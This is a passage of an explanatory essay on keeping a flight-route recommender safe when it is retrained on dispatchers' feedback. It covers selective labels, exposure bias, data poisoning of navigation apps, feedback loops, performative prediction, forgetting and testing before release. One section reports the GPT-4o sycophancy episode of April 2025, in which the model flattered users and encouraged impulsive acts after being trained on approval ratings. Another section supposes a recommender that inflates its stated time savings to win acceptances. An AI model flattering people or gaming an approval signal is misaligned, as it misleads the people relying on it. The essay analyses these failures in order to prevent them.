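| Chance of being shown | B 90%, C 10%, canned route 100% | Rarely shown routes look unpopular |
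| Response and reason | Opened at 14:07; chose the canned route at 14:09; "storm too close" | Danger, habit and haste look alike |
| Model version | Week 31 | Engineers mix up responses to different versions |
| Outcome | Route flown, the storm's actual path, fuel left at landing | Acceptance becomes the only measure of success |

NASA's trial recorded much of this. McNally and colleagues saved all the input data so that they could replay any situation. They also recorded the time of each click and any changes staff made to the route. A short questionnaire about the reasons for each decision popped up straight afterwards. Flyways' filtering of responses would be hard to do well without answers like these. The questions need to be quick to answer, though, or a dispatcher with 19 other flights will pick the first reason listed.

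### Only the flown route has an outcome

Even a perfect log can't record what would have happened on a route that no aircraft flew. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. The judge's decisions therefore determine which cases have a known outcome, or label, and those cases are not a random sample.

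*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from lending. Repayment records exist only for loans that a loan officer approved, so they can show whether a model would be right to refuse one of those loans, but not whether it would be right to approve a loan the officer refused. Past data are therefore good for testing a more cautious model but bad for testing a bolder one, which in routing is more likely to be dangerous.

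Suppose the developer compares an update with 7,000 past flights. For 5,600 of them, the update recommends the route the aircraft flew, and 14 of those flights had to detour around a storm. For the other 1,400, it recommends a different route. If none of those 1,400 flights would have needed a detour on the recommended route, the update's detour rate is 14 in 7,000, or 0.2%. If all of them would have, it is 1,414 in 7,000, or 20.2%. The developer can't narrow this range without further assumptions.

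D'Amour explains how a randomised trial can narrow it. If the airline gives different advice to two groups of dispatchers, each group will fly some routes that the other would have refused. But the method assumes that a decision about one case does not affect the outcome of another, which is false whenever flight routes share a crowded sector.

Routing does have one advantage over bail. Weather radar shows where a storm went whichever route the aircraft took, so the developer can check afterwards whether a refused route would have met it. But outcomes alone are a poor measure of dispatchers' decisions. Suppose they refuse 100 routes that each have a 10% chance of running into a storm. About 90 would have turned out fine, so the dispatchers would look wrong 90% of the time. They were still right to refuse if meeting the storm would be more than ten times as bad as taking the detour. A model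 trained to predict whether a route turned out fine, with no weight on how bad the failures were, would learn to recommend all 100.

### Correcting for what the software showed

The software's choice of which routes to show distorts the log before any dispatcher responds. Suppose it has shown route type A 900 times and type B 100 times, and dispatchers accepted A 270 times and B 40 times. If the developer trains the model on raw counts of accepted routes, A looks almost seven times as popular. But dispatchers accepted 40% of the B routes they saw and only 30% of the A routes. This distortion is called **exposure bias**. Routes that the software already prefers collect more acceptances because dispatchers see them more often.

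The usual correction is **inverse-propensity weighting**, in which "propensity" means the chance that the software would show a route:

*estimated acceptance rate = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ)*

*N* is the total number of occasions, and the sum covers those on which the software showed that type of route. For each one, *yᵢ* is 1 if the dispatcher accepted the route and 0 otherwise, and *pᵢ* is the chance that the software would show that type. The sum is 270/0.9 = 300 for A and 40/0.1 = 400 for B. Dividing by *N* = 1,000 gives estimated acceptance rates of 30% and 40%.

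Simple percentages give the same answer here. The formula becomes useful when the chance of being shown depends on the situation. Suppose half of the 1,000 occasions were calm and half stormy, and the software showed B on 90 calm occasions but only 10 stormy ones. Dispatchers accepted B on 39 of the 90 and one of the 10, and they accepted 30% of A routes in both conditions. The chance of showing B was 18% in calm weather and 2% in storms, so the formula gives B (39/0.18 + 1/0.02)/1,000, or about 27%. A now scores higher than B, because B's simple percentage was 40% only because the software showed it mostly in calm weather.

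That estimate is fragile because the single acceptance in stormy weather counts as 50. If dispatchers had accepted two of the ten stormy routes, B would have scored about 32% and beaten A. Developers should be wary of an update that depends on a single acceptance.

The formula fails for a route type that had no chance of being shown. The log has no responses to weight, so the sum is zero however good the route is. This is common because a recommender that shows only its top-ranked route never shows the alternatives in the same situation. The developer could have the software choose at random between routes of nearly equal cost that have all passed the fixed limits, and record each route's chance of being chosen. These records would also help with off-policy evaluation, which uses old logs to estimate how a new version would perform.

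The weighting also corrects only for the software's choices. Dispatchers then decide which routes aircraft will fly, and nobody knows the chance that a given dispatcher would have accepted a given route. That chance may depend on something missing from the log, such as a phone call from a control centre. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that common corrections require every case to have some chance of getting an outcome, which is rarely realistic. If dispatchers always refuse routes through the core of a thunderstorm, for example, there will be no such flights to learn from. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only if a similar condition holds and the recorded data account for which cases were selected. It gives a range instead when the decision-maker can see information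 that wasn't recorded.

### Learning preferences from chosen routes

Another approach is to learn from the routes that people choose, including those they put together themselves after refusing a suggestion. **Inverse reinforcement learning** works backwards from people's choices to the costs that would explain them. One common version assumes that people usually choose cheaper routes but sometimes don't:

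*chance of choosing route r = exp(−cost(r)) / sum of exp(−cost) over all the routes*

Suppose dispatchers can choose between a short route close to a storm and a route that takes nine minutes longer but stays well clear. They choose the longer one 80% of the time, or four times as often as the short one. According to the formula, the short route's total cost is therefore higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. If other choices show that each extra minute adds 0.1 to the cost, the nine minutes add 0.9. Being close to the storm then adds 0.9 + 1.39 = 2.29, about as much as 23 extra minutes of flying. In practice, the software starts with a guess at such costs, predicts which routes people will choose, and adjusts the costs to bring its predictions closer to the routes they actually chose.

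*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes a model trained this way on about 110 million trips across a road network with some 200 million states, or road segments. To limit computation, the method considers many possible turns for a limited number of steps, then assumes the driver takes the best remaining path. With ten steps, it trained 70% faster than a classic method.

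The new model predicted a driver's exact route 15.9% more often than Google's earlier approach, which combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties. The gain for two-wheelers such as mopeds was 24.1%, and both gains are relative. For driving, the share of exact matches rose from about 43% to about 50%, so about half of the drivers still took a different route from the one the model predicted.

Google's data wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and drivers used the road. The model learned to cancel the penalty for private access and recommended the road. But if enough drivers trespassed on a road that really was private, the model could learn to cancel that penalty too. It could also learn to override the closure of the military area that is usually empty on Fridays, so the closure should stay in force until someone has checked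 the data.

Different reasons can also explain the same choices. Dispatchers may avoid a waypoint because of turbulence or because the FAA keeps refusing it, and their routes will look identical either way. If the FAA then starts approving it, a model that has linked the avoidance to turbulence will keep avoiding the waypoint. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some preferences that users don't have, even after much effort to clean the data. Their trip data also came from people using Google's navigation, so some drivers were presumably just following its directions.

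The invented airline collects 7,000 responses a week, so it would need about 300 years to match Google's 110 million trips. Google's largest model has 360 million parameters, many of which apply to a single stretch of road. With far less data, an airline could reliably estimate a few dozen penalties, such as those for a minute's delay or for passing close to a storm. A person can read a list that short before each release and ask why, for example, the storm penalty has fallen.

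### When the safety check also supplies the labels

The dispatcher is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. If the developer also trains the software to win the dispatcher's approval, this check gradually loses its value.

Suppose that out of 100 unsafe routes, 90 have faults that dispatchers can see, such as a storm on the weather map. The other 10 have hidden faults, such as an underestimated delay that leaves too little fuel in the plan. Dispatchers reject the 90 and accept the 10, so they catch 90%. Training on their responses cuts the number of routes with visible faults from 90 to 10. The 10 routes with hidden faults remain, because the training data label them as good. Dispatchers now catch 10 of 20 unsafe routes, or 50%, although they are just as careful as before.

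This update has done no direct harm, because the number of unsafe routes that get through is still 10. But dispatchers now refuse fewer routes, and a manager could respond by giving each of them more flights. Dispatchers who rarely see a bad route may also start to check less carefully. More unsafe routes get through if the hidden fault makes a route look cheaper, as an underestimated delay would. Training then pushes the model to recommend such routes more often, and nothing in the dispatchers' responses counteracts this.

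The developer therefore needs some labels from other sources. Flight records can show how much fuel was left at landing and how close the aircraft came to a storm. Experienced off-duty dispatchers could also review accepted routes without knowing which ones the software suggested.

Random sampling would find few unsafe routes. Under the earlier assumptions, one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe and dispatchers miss one in ten of those, so about one accepted route in 3,000 at the invented airline is unsafe. Reviewers who checked 100 randomly chosen accepted routes a week would find one roughly every 30 weeks. They should concentrate on routes with thin fuel margins or nearby storms, and keep a small random sample for faults nobody has thought of.

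### False data

The users described so far misled the model unintentionally, but in **data poisoning**, someone deliberately plants false data for a model to learn from. Road navigation is more exposed to this than flight planning because almost anyone can send data to a navigation app.

In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), Wang, Wang and colleagues used software to imitate phones in moving cars and sent false locations to Waze. On an empty road, one slow simulated car was enough to make Waze show a traffic jam. Waze rerouted a user once a detour looked quicker. The team worked on remote roads, mostly in the early hours, and stopped if a real user came near.

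Fake cars could override the speeds reported by real drivers. Wang and colleagues inferred that Waze gave extra weight to the speed of the larger group of cars. Suppose three fake cars report 25 mph on a highway and two real ones report 65 mph. The plain average is 41 mph, just above the 40 mph at which Waze showed congestion on such roads. The inferred formula gives about 31 mph, so Waze would show a jam. In one test, three slow virtual cars kept a false jam going for 50 minutes, even though two fast ones passed every ten minutes. A single script could register 1,000 fake accounts in a day.

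In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert got a similar result with real phones. He pulled a handcart holding 99 of them, all running Google Maps, along streets in Berlin, and the app showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty road.

Both tricks corrupted live data, so the false jam would disappear at a later refresh. But if a company kept the records and trained its recommender on them, the effect could last longer.

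Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that records which phones have been near each other. The server gives one phone a random code to broadcast over Wi-Fi, and another phone proves that it is nearby by reporting the code. Over time, these records form a network. Imaginary cars can join it only through the attacker's real phones, so they form a cluster with few links to everyone else. In simulations with 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones, the method identified almost all the fakes when the attacker had one real phone. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to make the method no better than guessing. It would have been less effective against Weckert, whose phones were physically on the street.

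Wang and colleagues also suggest checking that a device uses a mobile network, limiting how often it can report, and verifying new accounts. A determined attacker can get around each of these, for example with disposable phone numbers. They warn against ignoring reports that contradict each other, because an attacker could then silence honest users by contradicting them.

Most of these defences would add little in an operations centre, because the airline knows who its dispatchers are and an outsider can't register 1,000 fake ones. The remaining risks are a stolen login, a dispatcher with a grudge, and carelessness. Dispatchers who feared for their jobs might also have a reason to refuse good routes. Saleh told Kwon that Alaska had assured the dispatchers' union from the first day that Flyways was not meant to replace them.

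One desk supplies only 2% of the invented airline's training data, but it may supply most of the data for one route. If the software makes 28 recommendations a week for Seattle to New York and one desk handles 21 of them, that desk provides 75% of the responses. The developer can cap each person's influence on each route. It can also retrain the model without each desk's data in turn and see which recommendations change. Someone should review the responses behind any large change, though the change would not prove bad faith.

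The warning about contradictory reports does apply here, because a filter that discards unusual responses could remove the response of the one dispatcher who has noticed a real hazard. Under the earlier rule for cautious changes, one credible warning could hold back a route for a day, while several dispatchers would have to agree before the model learned to recommend routes closer to storms.

Pooling data between airlines would weaken the protection that comes from taking feedback only from a closed group. Every dispatcher would still be licensed and identifiable, but their responses would also affect the routes of their employer's competitors. An airline that kept rejecting routes through a busy corridor could train the shared model to avoid it, then send its own flights through the space its rivals had left.

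## How repeated retraining changes the recommendations

A recommender's behaviour can drift even if every dispatcher answers honestly, because each version of the model influences the data used to train the next. This cycle is a **feedback loop**, and the invented airline repeats it 52 times a year. A developer can correct the exposure bias in a single batch of data, but if it is left uncorrected, it can grow with every update.

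### Popularity that feeds on itself

In a simple example, two routes from Seattle to New York, A and B, are equally good, and dispatchers like them equally. Each starts with one acceptance on record. For each flight, the software shows one route, and the chance that it shows A equals A's share of all past acceptances. Each new acceptance therefore makes the software more likely to show that route again.

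Mathematicians call this process a **Pólya urn**, after George Pólya. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Routes A and B likewise start with one acceptance each, so the first new acceptance is equally likely to go to either. If A gets it, A has two acceptances out of three, so its chance of getting the next is 2/3. The chance that A gets both of the first two new acceptances is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that B gets both is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one each. Likewise, after any number of new acceptances, every possible split is equally likely.

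In the long run, A's share of acceptances settles at a value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. Half the time, one route ends up with more than 75% of acceptances, and a fifth of the time with more than 90%. The log then looks like evidence of a strong preference, although no dispatcher has one. Refusals slow the process but don't change the result, because they add nothing to the record.

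Early luck matters much less if the routes start with more data. If each route started with 50 acceptances, route A's final share would fall between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Early luck therefore affects new routes and rarely flown city pairs the most.

If dispatchers accept A 30% of the time and B 40%, B eventually wins, but this can take a long time. With 28 recommendations a week, as in the earlier Seattle example, there is about a 15% chance that A would still be ahead after a year. A recommender that always shows its top-ranked route can do worse than the urn, even if it ranks routes by acceptance rate. If dispatchers accept a route 30% of the time, there is about a 17% chance that they will refuse it the first five times it is shown. The software might then never show it again.

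Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the effect of retraining on other kinds of recommender. In the simulations, 100 users chose from a stock of items that grew at every step. When the recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than their tastes justified, but the effect then faded. When the recommenders retrained at every step, the choices kept becoming more alike, with no matching gain for the users. This happened with all four ordinary types of recommender, but not with one that recommended at random. Users who benefited less tended to be those whose choices had become most like someone else's.

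The simulated users could choose each item only once. Dispatchers can use the same route every day, which probably makes it easier for a feedback loop to form.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulated users whose tastes change too. A click raised a user's interest in an item, and ignoring the item lowered it. The software showed five items at a time from a pool of 100. Four of the five recommenders tested soon narrowed to the handful of items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure. The fifth chose items at random, and the user's tastes still drifted, though slowly. Dispatchers might also come to like routes they see often, since a familiar route is quicker to check. But fuel and weather limit how attractive a bad route can become, and the simulation had no such limits.

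The clearest measurement of retraining's effect comes from a simulation of restaurant recommendations. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) used location data from real residents to simulate about three years of meals in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They compared recommenders that retrained every week with identical ones that trained once. By the end, between 21% and 71% of food venues had no simulated visitors under weekly retraining, depending on the city and algorithm, compared with 5% to 30% without it. Retraining accounted for more than half of the loss in every case. The main runs assumed that people followed every recommendation, so the feedback loop was much stronger than it would be among dispatchers who accept 30% of recommendations.

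A loop like this can be hard for any one user to notice. In an earlier simulation of New York and Tokyo, *The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) found that recommenders made each person's choice of venues more varied while concentrating the city's visits on fewer places. Similarly, a dispatcher used to canned routes could see more variety while the airline's flights converged on the same few corridors.

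Evidence from road navigation shows how recommendations change traffic, but not how retraining on that traffic changes later recommendations. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from services such as Google Maps and TomTom. They counted how many road segments at least one car used. Low adoption increased the number by at most about 1%. Once adoption passed a threshold between 25% and 50%, the number fell, and at full adoption it was 4% to 14% lower than with no adoption. Different services' routes overlapped by 76% on average, so having several competitors did little to spread the traffic. The simulation did not retrain the services on the traffic they produced. Retraining might have concentrated the traffic further, but nobody has measured this.

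The usual remedy is **randomised exploration**, in which the software sometimes shows a route other than the one it ranks highest. Randomness alone does little in the urn model. If the software picks between A and B by coin toss 10% of the time, their shares move back towards 50%, but the number of acceptances has to grow about a thousandfold to halve their distance from 50%. The random choices are useful because they provide evidence from which the weighting described earlier can recover what dispatchers actually prefer, as long as the developer applies it in every retraining. In a preliminary test of weighting with repeated training, Chaney and colleagues found that it could make users both less alike and better off.

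Exploration uses extra fuel and time. If the software explores on 10% of its recommendations at the invented airline, it makes 100 exploratory recommendations a day, and dispatchers accept 30 of them. If those 30 routes average two minutes longer than the top-ranked ones, the fleet flies an extra hour and burns about 2.4 more tonnes of fuel each day. Dispatchers are responsible for their own flights and might reasonably object to a slower route that only helps the developer learn. Restricting exploration to routes of nearly equal predicted cost reduces the extra fuel and time, but the software then never tests a good route that it has badly underrated.

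More exploration does not always slow the narrowing of recommendations. Jiang and colleagues found that adding a little noise to a recommender with a perfect model of its users' tastes made its recommendations narrow faster, because the noise helped it find the items that captured users' interest most quickly. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the narrowing.

Another option is to promote neglected choices deliberately. When Weng and colleagues did this in Boston, the number of venues without visitors fell by between 54% and 75%, while accuracy on past data fell by up to 15%. The change would have failed an ordinary accuracy test, which measures that loss but can't detect a benefit that appears only after people follow the new recommendations.

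### Forecasts that change the traffic

Forecasts can also create feedback. If Flyways predicts long delays on the northern approach to New York, some dispatchers will choose another route and the delays will be shorter than predicted. A model retrained on those shorter delays will then recommend the northern approach again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction **performative** if it influences the outcome it predicts. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), contrasts traffic forecasts, which can be self-defeating, with content recommendations, which can be self-fulfilling.

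A simple formula shows how this affects retraining:

*next delay = 10 + e × forecast delay, or zero if that is negative*

Delays are in minutes, and *e* measures how strongly traffic responds to the forecast. If *e* is −0.5, each extra minute of forecast delay drives away enough flights to cut the actual delay by half a minute. After each week, the developer retrains the model so that its forecast equals that week's observed delay. In the last column of the table, the forecast moves only halfway to the observed delay.

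| Forecast, in minutes | *e* = −0.5 | *e* = −1.2 | *e* = −1.2, moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| After 2 updates | 7.5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| After 3 updates | 6.3 | 0 | 4.6 |
| After 4 updates | 6.9 | 10 | 4.5 |

With *e* at −0.5, the forecast settles near 6.7 minutes, which matches the delay it causes. With *e* at −1.2, it alternates between 10 and 0 minutes indefinitely and is wrong every week. A correct forecast exists at about 4.5 minutes, but full retraining overshoots it every time. An engineer who checked each new model against only the last batch of data would find a perfect fit.

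Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for retraining to settle down:

*ε < γ / β*

Here *ε* is the sensitivity, or how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The size of the shift is the least work needed to turn one distribution of data into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far. *γ* is the minimum curvature of the error curve, which must curve enough to pull each new model firmly towards a single best answer. *β* limits how quickly the slope of that curve can change when the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most *εβ/γ*. If that number is below 1, the models converge on a single **stable point**, a model that further retraining would leave unchanged. In the delay example, with half the squared error as the measure of error, *γ* and *β* are both 1 and *ε* is the size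 of *e*, so the condition is that *e* lies between −1 and 1.

When the condition isn't met, retraining may still converge, but nothing guarantees it. Perdomo and colleagues construct counterexamples for each assumption. In one, the model alternates forever because the error has no curvature, no matter how weakly the data respond. A neural network's error generally lacks the required curvature in the network's internal numbers *θ*, so the guarantee doesn't cover neural networks. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which isn't true here because dispatchers and airlines learn from experience. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) points out, for example, that drivers may learn to ignore the advice if everyone receives the same shortest route and it keeps filling up.

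A forecast affects flight delays more when more flights follow it. Suppose *e* is proportional to the share of flights in a corridor that use the same forecast, and would be −1.2 if they all did. For an airline with 10% of the traffic, *e* would be −0.12 and retraining would settle quickly. Once more than about 83% of the flights used the forecast, retraining would start to oscillate, even though nobody had changed the model or the retraining schedule. A system used by several large airlines, or by the FAA, is therefore more likely to oscillate than the trials at Alaska suggest.

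Even when retraining converges, the result can be bad. Suppose airlines respond to a forecast queue by sending flights early to beat it, which makes the queue longer, so that *e* is +0.5. The forecast climbs from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and settles at 20. At that point the forecast is perfectly accurate, but the delay is twice what it would have been if the model had forecast none. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example in which retraining converges on the worst model available. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) describes the same danger in a toy model of road navigation, where a system looks good because it has shaped the traffic to suit its own measure of success. Accuracy on recent data can't reveal this problem, so the developer would have to compare the total delay with the delay under a different forecast.

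**Damped updates** can stop the oscillation. The developer moves the model only part of the way towards what the latest data suggest:

*new forecast = old forecast + s × (observed delay − old forecast)*

With *s* at 0.5, the case that alternated between 10 and 0 settles within about three updates, as the table shows. Damping doesn't help when a forecast strongly reinforces itself. If *e* were +1.2, the forecast would grow without limit at any step size, and a smaller step would only slow the growth. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that small-step retraining converges, but their proof covers a narrower range of sensitivities than the one for full retraining, so it doesn't show that damping helps in general.

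A related approach is to train on data from more than one version. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that training on data from the last two versions guarantees convergence at sensitivities about a third higher than training on the latest alone, by the paper's own measure of sensitivity. Going back more than five versions gives a weaker guarantee than using only the latest.

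Damping slows learning when conditions really have changed. If a runway closure adds ten minutes to every arrival, a model with *s* at 0.5 adds only five minutes to its estimate in the first week, and is still more than half a minute short after four weeks. After the first update, the fuel plan for an aircraft that burns 2.4 tonnes an hour would be 0.2 tonnes short. Someone should enter a known closure as data, as with the withdrawn shortcut, and use damping only for patterns that nobody can look up.

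### Training on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become **sycophantic**, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI explained the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the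 ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company gave no measurements of each change's separate effect, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

Changes that look harmless could combine in this way. Suppose the developer of a route recommender scores route A at 0.8 for results and 0.3 for dispatchers' approval, and route B at 0.6 and 0.7. If results have a weight of 80% and approval 20%, A wins by 0.70 to 0.62. The developer then adds a second approval signal, such as how quickly dispatchers accept a route, on which the routes also score 0.3 and 0.7. If results now have a weight of 60% and each approval signal 20%, B wins by 0.64 to 0.60, although A would still have won with either signal alone at 20%.

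OpenAI's standard evaluations before release showed no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It trusted the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the model, and later called this the wrong decision. The live comparison counted thumbs-up ratings among its measures, so a model trained to win approval was likely to do well on it.

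The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

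A route recommender trained on dispatchers' approval should be less likely to go wrong in the way GPT-4o did. Unlike chatbot users, dispatchers are legally responsible for what they accept, and they refuse most of what they see. There is also no flattery in a route, and the airline can measure how it turned out. Fixed limits would block the worst routes however popular they became. The GPT-4o case is therefore poor evidence about how often or how badly such a recommender would go wrong.

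A live trial that counts acceptances will favour a model trained to win them. A recommender can please dispatchers by offering canned routes or by overstating its benefits. Suppose dispatchers accept 30% of routes with a stated saving of five minutes and 45% of those with a stated saving of eight. If training on acceptances can also change the stated saving, the model can raise its acceptance rate by half without saving any more time. Dispatchers would probably notice eventually, but by then several versions of the model might have learned from their clicks.

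The remedy is to train the recommender on actual outcomes, such as flying time, fuel burned and distance from storms, and to give dispatchers' approval a smaller role. The module that predicts savings should learn only from measured savings, so that dispatchers' clicks can't inflate its predictions.

Outcomes are noisy, though, so learning from them is slow. A flight may arrive late because of its route, a headwind or a queue for the gate. If flying times on a route vary with a standard deviation of ten minutes, the airline needs about 1,600 flights on each of two routes to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-minute difference between them at the 5% significance level. With 14 flights a week on each, that would take more than two years. Pooling data from similar routes speeds this up, but it assumes that what holds for one holds for the others. The airline also gets no outcome for a refused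 route, and the worst outcomes are too rare to train on. Dispatchers' refusals, with their reasons, are still the best source of information about these cases, so removing approval from training altogether would be a mistake.

### Forgetting winter

Retraining a recommender on new data can also make it much worse at a task it could already do, if the new data contains no examples of that task. This is called **catastrophic forgetting**. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after a small neural network that had learned one set of addition facts lost them while learning a second set.

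It happens because the same internal numbers serve several purposes. Suppose a model predicts the delay from a storm by adding two learned numbers, *a* for any storm and *b* as an extra for winter storms. After a hard winter, *a* is 10 minutes and *b* is 15, so the model correctly predicts 25 minutes for a snowstorm. The developer then continues training the model only on data from a mild summer, when storms cause 4 minutes of delay. *a* falls to 4, while *b* stays at 15 because no summer flight involves it. The model now predicts 19 minutes for a snowstorm, although none of its training data shows that snowstorms have become milder. In the earlier checker example, the missing six minutes would use up all of route B's spare fuel.

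A real network has far more than two numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them which ones affect its recommendations during winter storms. Forgetting is also hard to see in an average error rate. If snowstorms affect 200 of the invented airline's 365,000 recommendations a year, the model could get all 200 wrong and that rate would rise by only about 0.05 percentage points.

Retraining from scratch on a moving window of recent data has a similar effect, simply because the old examples are gone. A model trained on the past four months has no winter examples when the first snow falls in November. After a mild winter, even a twelve-month window may contain very few severe storms. The simulation by Weng and colleagues used a four-month window, and the recommenders stopped suggesting any venue that had received no visits in that time. A restaurant could drop out after one bad spell and be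 unable to return. This is only indirect evidence about forgetting, because it concerns missing options rather than a lost skill. Air Space Intelligence has not published how far back the training data for Flyways goes.

**Replay** mixes old examples into each new round of training. In the two-number model, including last winter's snowstorms would raise *b* to 21 as *a* fell to 4, keeping the prediction at 25 minutes. The invented airline could keep about 1,000 examples from five years of snowstorms and add them all to each week's 7,000 new responses. These old examples would make up an eighth of the training data, far more than snowstorms' share of real flights, so the developer would have to check that the model's recommendations hadn't become too cautious in ordinary weather.

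Replay takes little storage but needs continual upkeep, because old examples can go out of date. When controllers withdrew the shortcut in the earlier example, the next week's data contained about 18 flights that showed the change. If the replay store held 50 older flights that had used the shortcut, the model would be trained on more evidence for it than against it. Someone has to work out which examples a change affects and mark them as out of date. Someone also has to decide which rare situations are worth keeping, and will probably think of snowstorms before volcanic ash.

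Keeping old data doesn't stop popular routes from becoming more popular because they are recommended more often. The recommenders in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues retrained on everything they had collected since the start, and users' choices still became increasingly alike. Old acceptances depend on which routes an earlier version showed, so stored data, like new data, needs a log of the probability that each route would be shown. For rare weather, the developer could avoid relying on old clicks by pairing the stored conditions with measured delays or with routes that experienced dispatchers have recently reviewed. Reviewing 1,000 stored snowstorms at three minutes each would take only about 50 hours of dispatchers' time.

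## Testing an updated model before release

Mixing old examples into the training data makes forgetting less likely, but a developer has to test each new version to find out whether the mixing worked. It makes sense to run the quick automatic tests before the slow ones that need people, so that most bad updates fail early.

### Five tests in order of cost

The first test covers the fixed limits. The separate checker blocks illegal routes whatever the model proposes, but a new release could break the connection between the model and the checker. Engineers can test that connection with routes they know to be illegal, such as one through a closed military area. They should also measure what share of the new version's own routes the checker blocks. If that share rises from 2% to 6%, dispatchers are as well protected as before for now, but the model is proposing more illegal routes and safety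 depends more on the checker.

The developer next runs the updated model on the **regression set**, a fixed collection of test situations that every new version must handle. It should contain far more rare events than ordinary traffic does, such as snowstorms, volcanic ash, sudden runway closures and failed weather feeds. Snowstorms used in training can't also serve as tests, because the model has already been trained on the answers. The invented airline could train on 800 of its 1,000 stored snowstorms and hold back the other 200. Few situations have a single right route, so each test needs a range of acceptable answers. A route might pass if it stays 20 miles from the storm, keeps the fuel reserve and adds no more than 15 minutes. Whenever dispatchers find a fault while the model is in service, the developer adds the situation where it occurred to the set.

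*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for evaluating systems built on language models, recommends testing each update on both a permanent regression set and a fresh set of changed conditions. For an airline that has just added Florida to its network, the fresh set would include last month's Florida thunderstorms.

In the third test, the developer runs the raw observations from logged days through both the old and new versions. This shows how often their recommendations differ in ordinary traffic, but the logged traffic doesn't change in response to the new advice. If the new version sends eight flights through a gap north of a storm, the replay still shows the gap as it was that day, so each flight appears to have room.

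In a closed-loop simulation, simulated dispatchers accept some of the recommended routes, those flights take up airspace, and the next recommendations take account of them. In the earlier example of eight flights sent through one sector, the simulation would show an overload whenever too many dispatchers accepted. The developer can't know how popular the new routes will be, so it should run the simulation at several acceptance rates. It can also simulate months of retraining to look for narrowing or oscillation. But a simulator built on the recommender's own forecasts will share their errors. The developer can check for this by simulating past days with the old version and comparing the simulated queues with the real ones.

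Finally, experienced dispatchers review the changed recommendations. They should see the old and new routes unlabelled and in random order. If an update changes 1% of recommendations, a replayed week gives 70 pairs to compare, which takes three and a half hours at three minutes each. The airline should decide beforehand which objections will block a release, because managers may be tempted to overrule them when the scores are good, as happened with GPT-4o.

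### Counting what changed

A simple measure of an update is the share of cases whose outcome differs between versions:

*D = share of situations x for which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)*

Here *g* is the outcome each version chooses. Abbas and colleagues define outcomes broadly, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the request to a person. For a route recommender, the outcomes might be showing a new route, showing a canned route or showing nothing. A difference between versions identifies a case to inspect, but not necessarily a fault, since the update may have corrected a mistake.

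Abbas and colleagues point out that the measure misses any change that leaves the type of outcome the same. If the updated model suggests a new route that passes 25 miles from a storm, where the old model's new route passed 40 miles away, the measure records no change. The developer could count every change of waypoints instead, but then a harmless detour around a waypoint would count as much as a dangerous shortcut. The developer therefore also needs to score whether each answer is right. Their paper proposes the measure but doesn't test it on a real system.

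*D* also depends on which cases the developer counts. Suppose an update changes every snowstorm route and nothing else. *D* is 50% on a regression set that is half snowstorms, but about 0.05% on a replayed year at the invented airline, where snowstorms are rare. The developer can use the regression set to detect the change and the replay to estimate how often dispatchers would encounter it.

Comparing each version only with the one before can hide a large total change. If each of 52 weekly updates changes a random 1% of recommendations and none changes back, about 41% will differ from the original after a year. The developer should also compare each version with a **frozen reference**, an approved earlier version that it keeps unchanged.

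### Updates that break what used to work

Suppose the old version gets 500 of 10,000 test cases wrong and the new one gets 400 wrong. The new version makes fewer errors overall, but it fails 150 cases that the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,350 | 150 |
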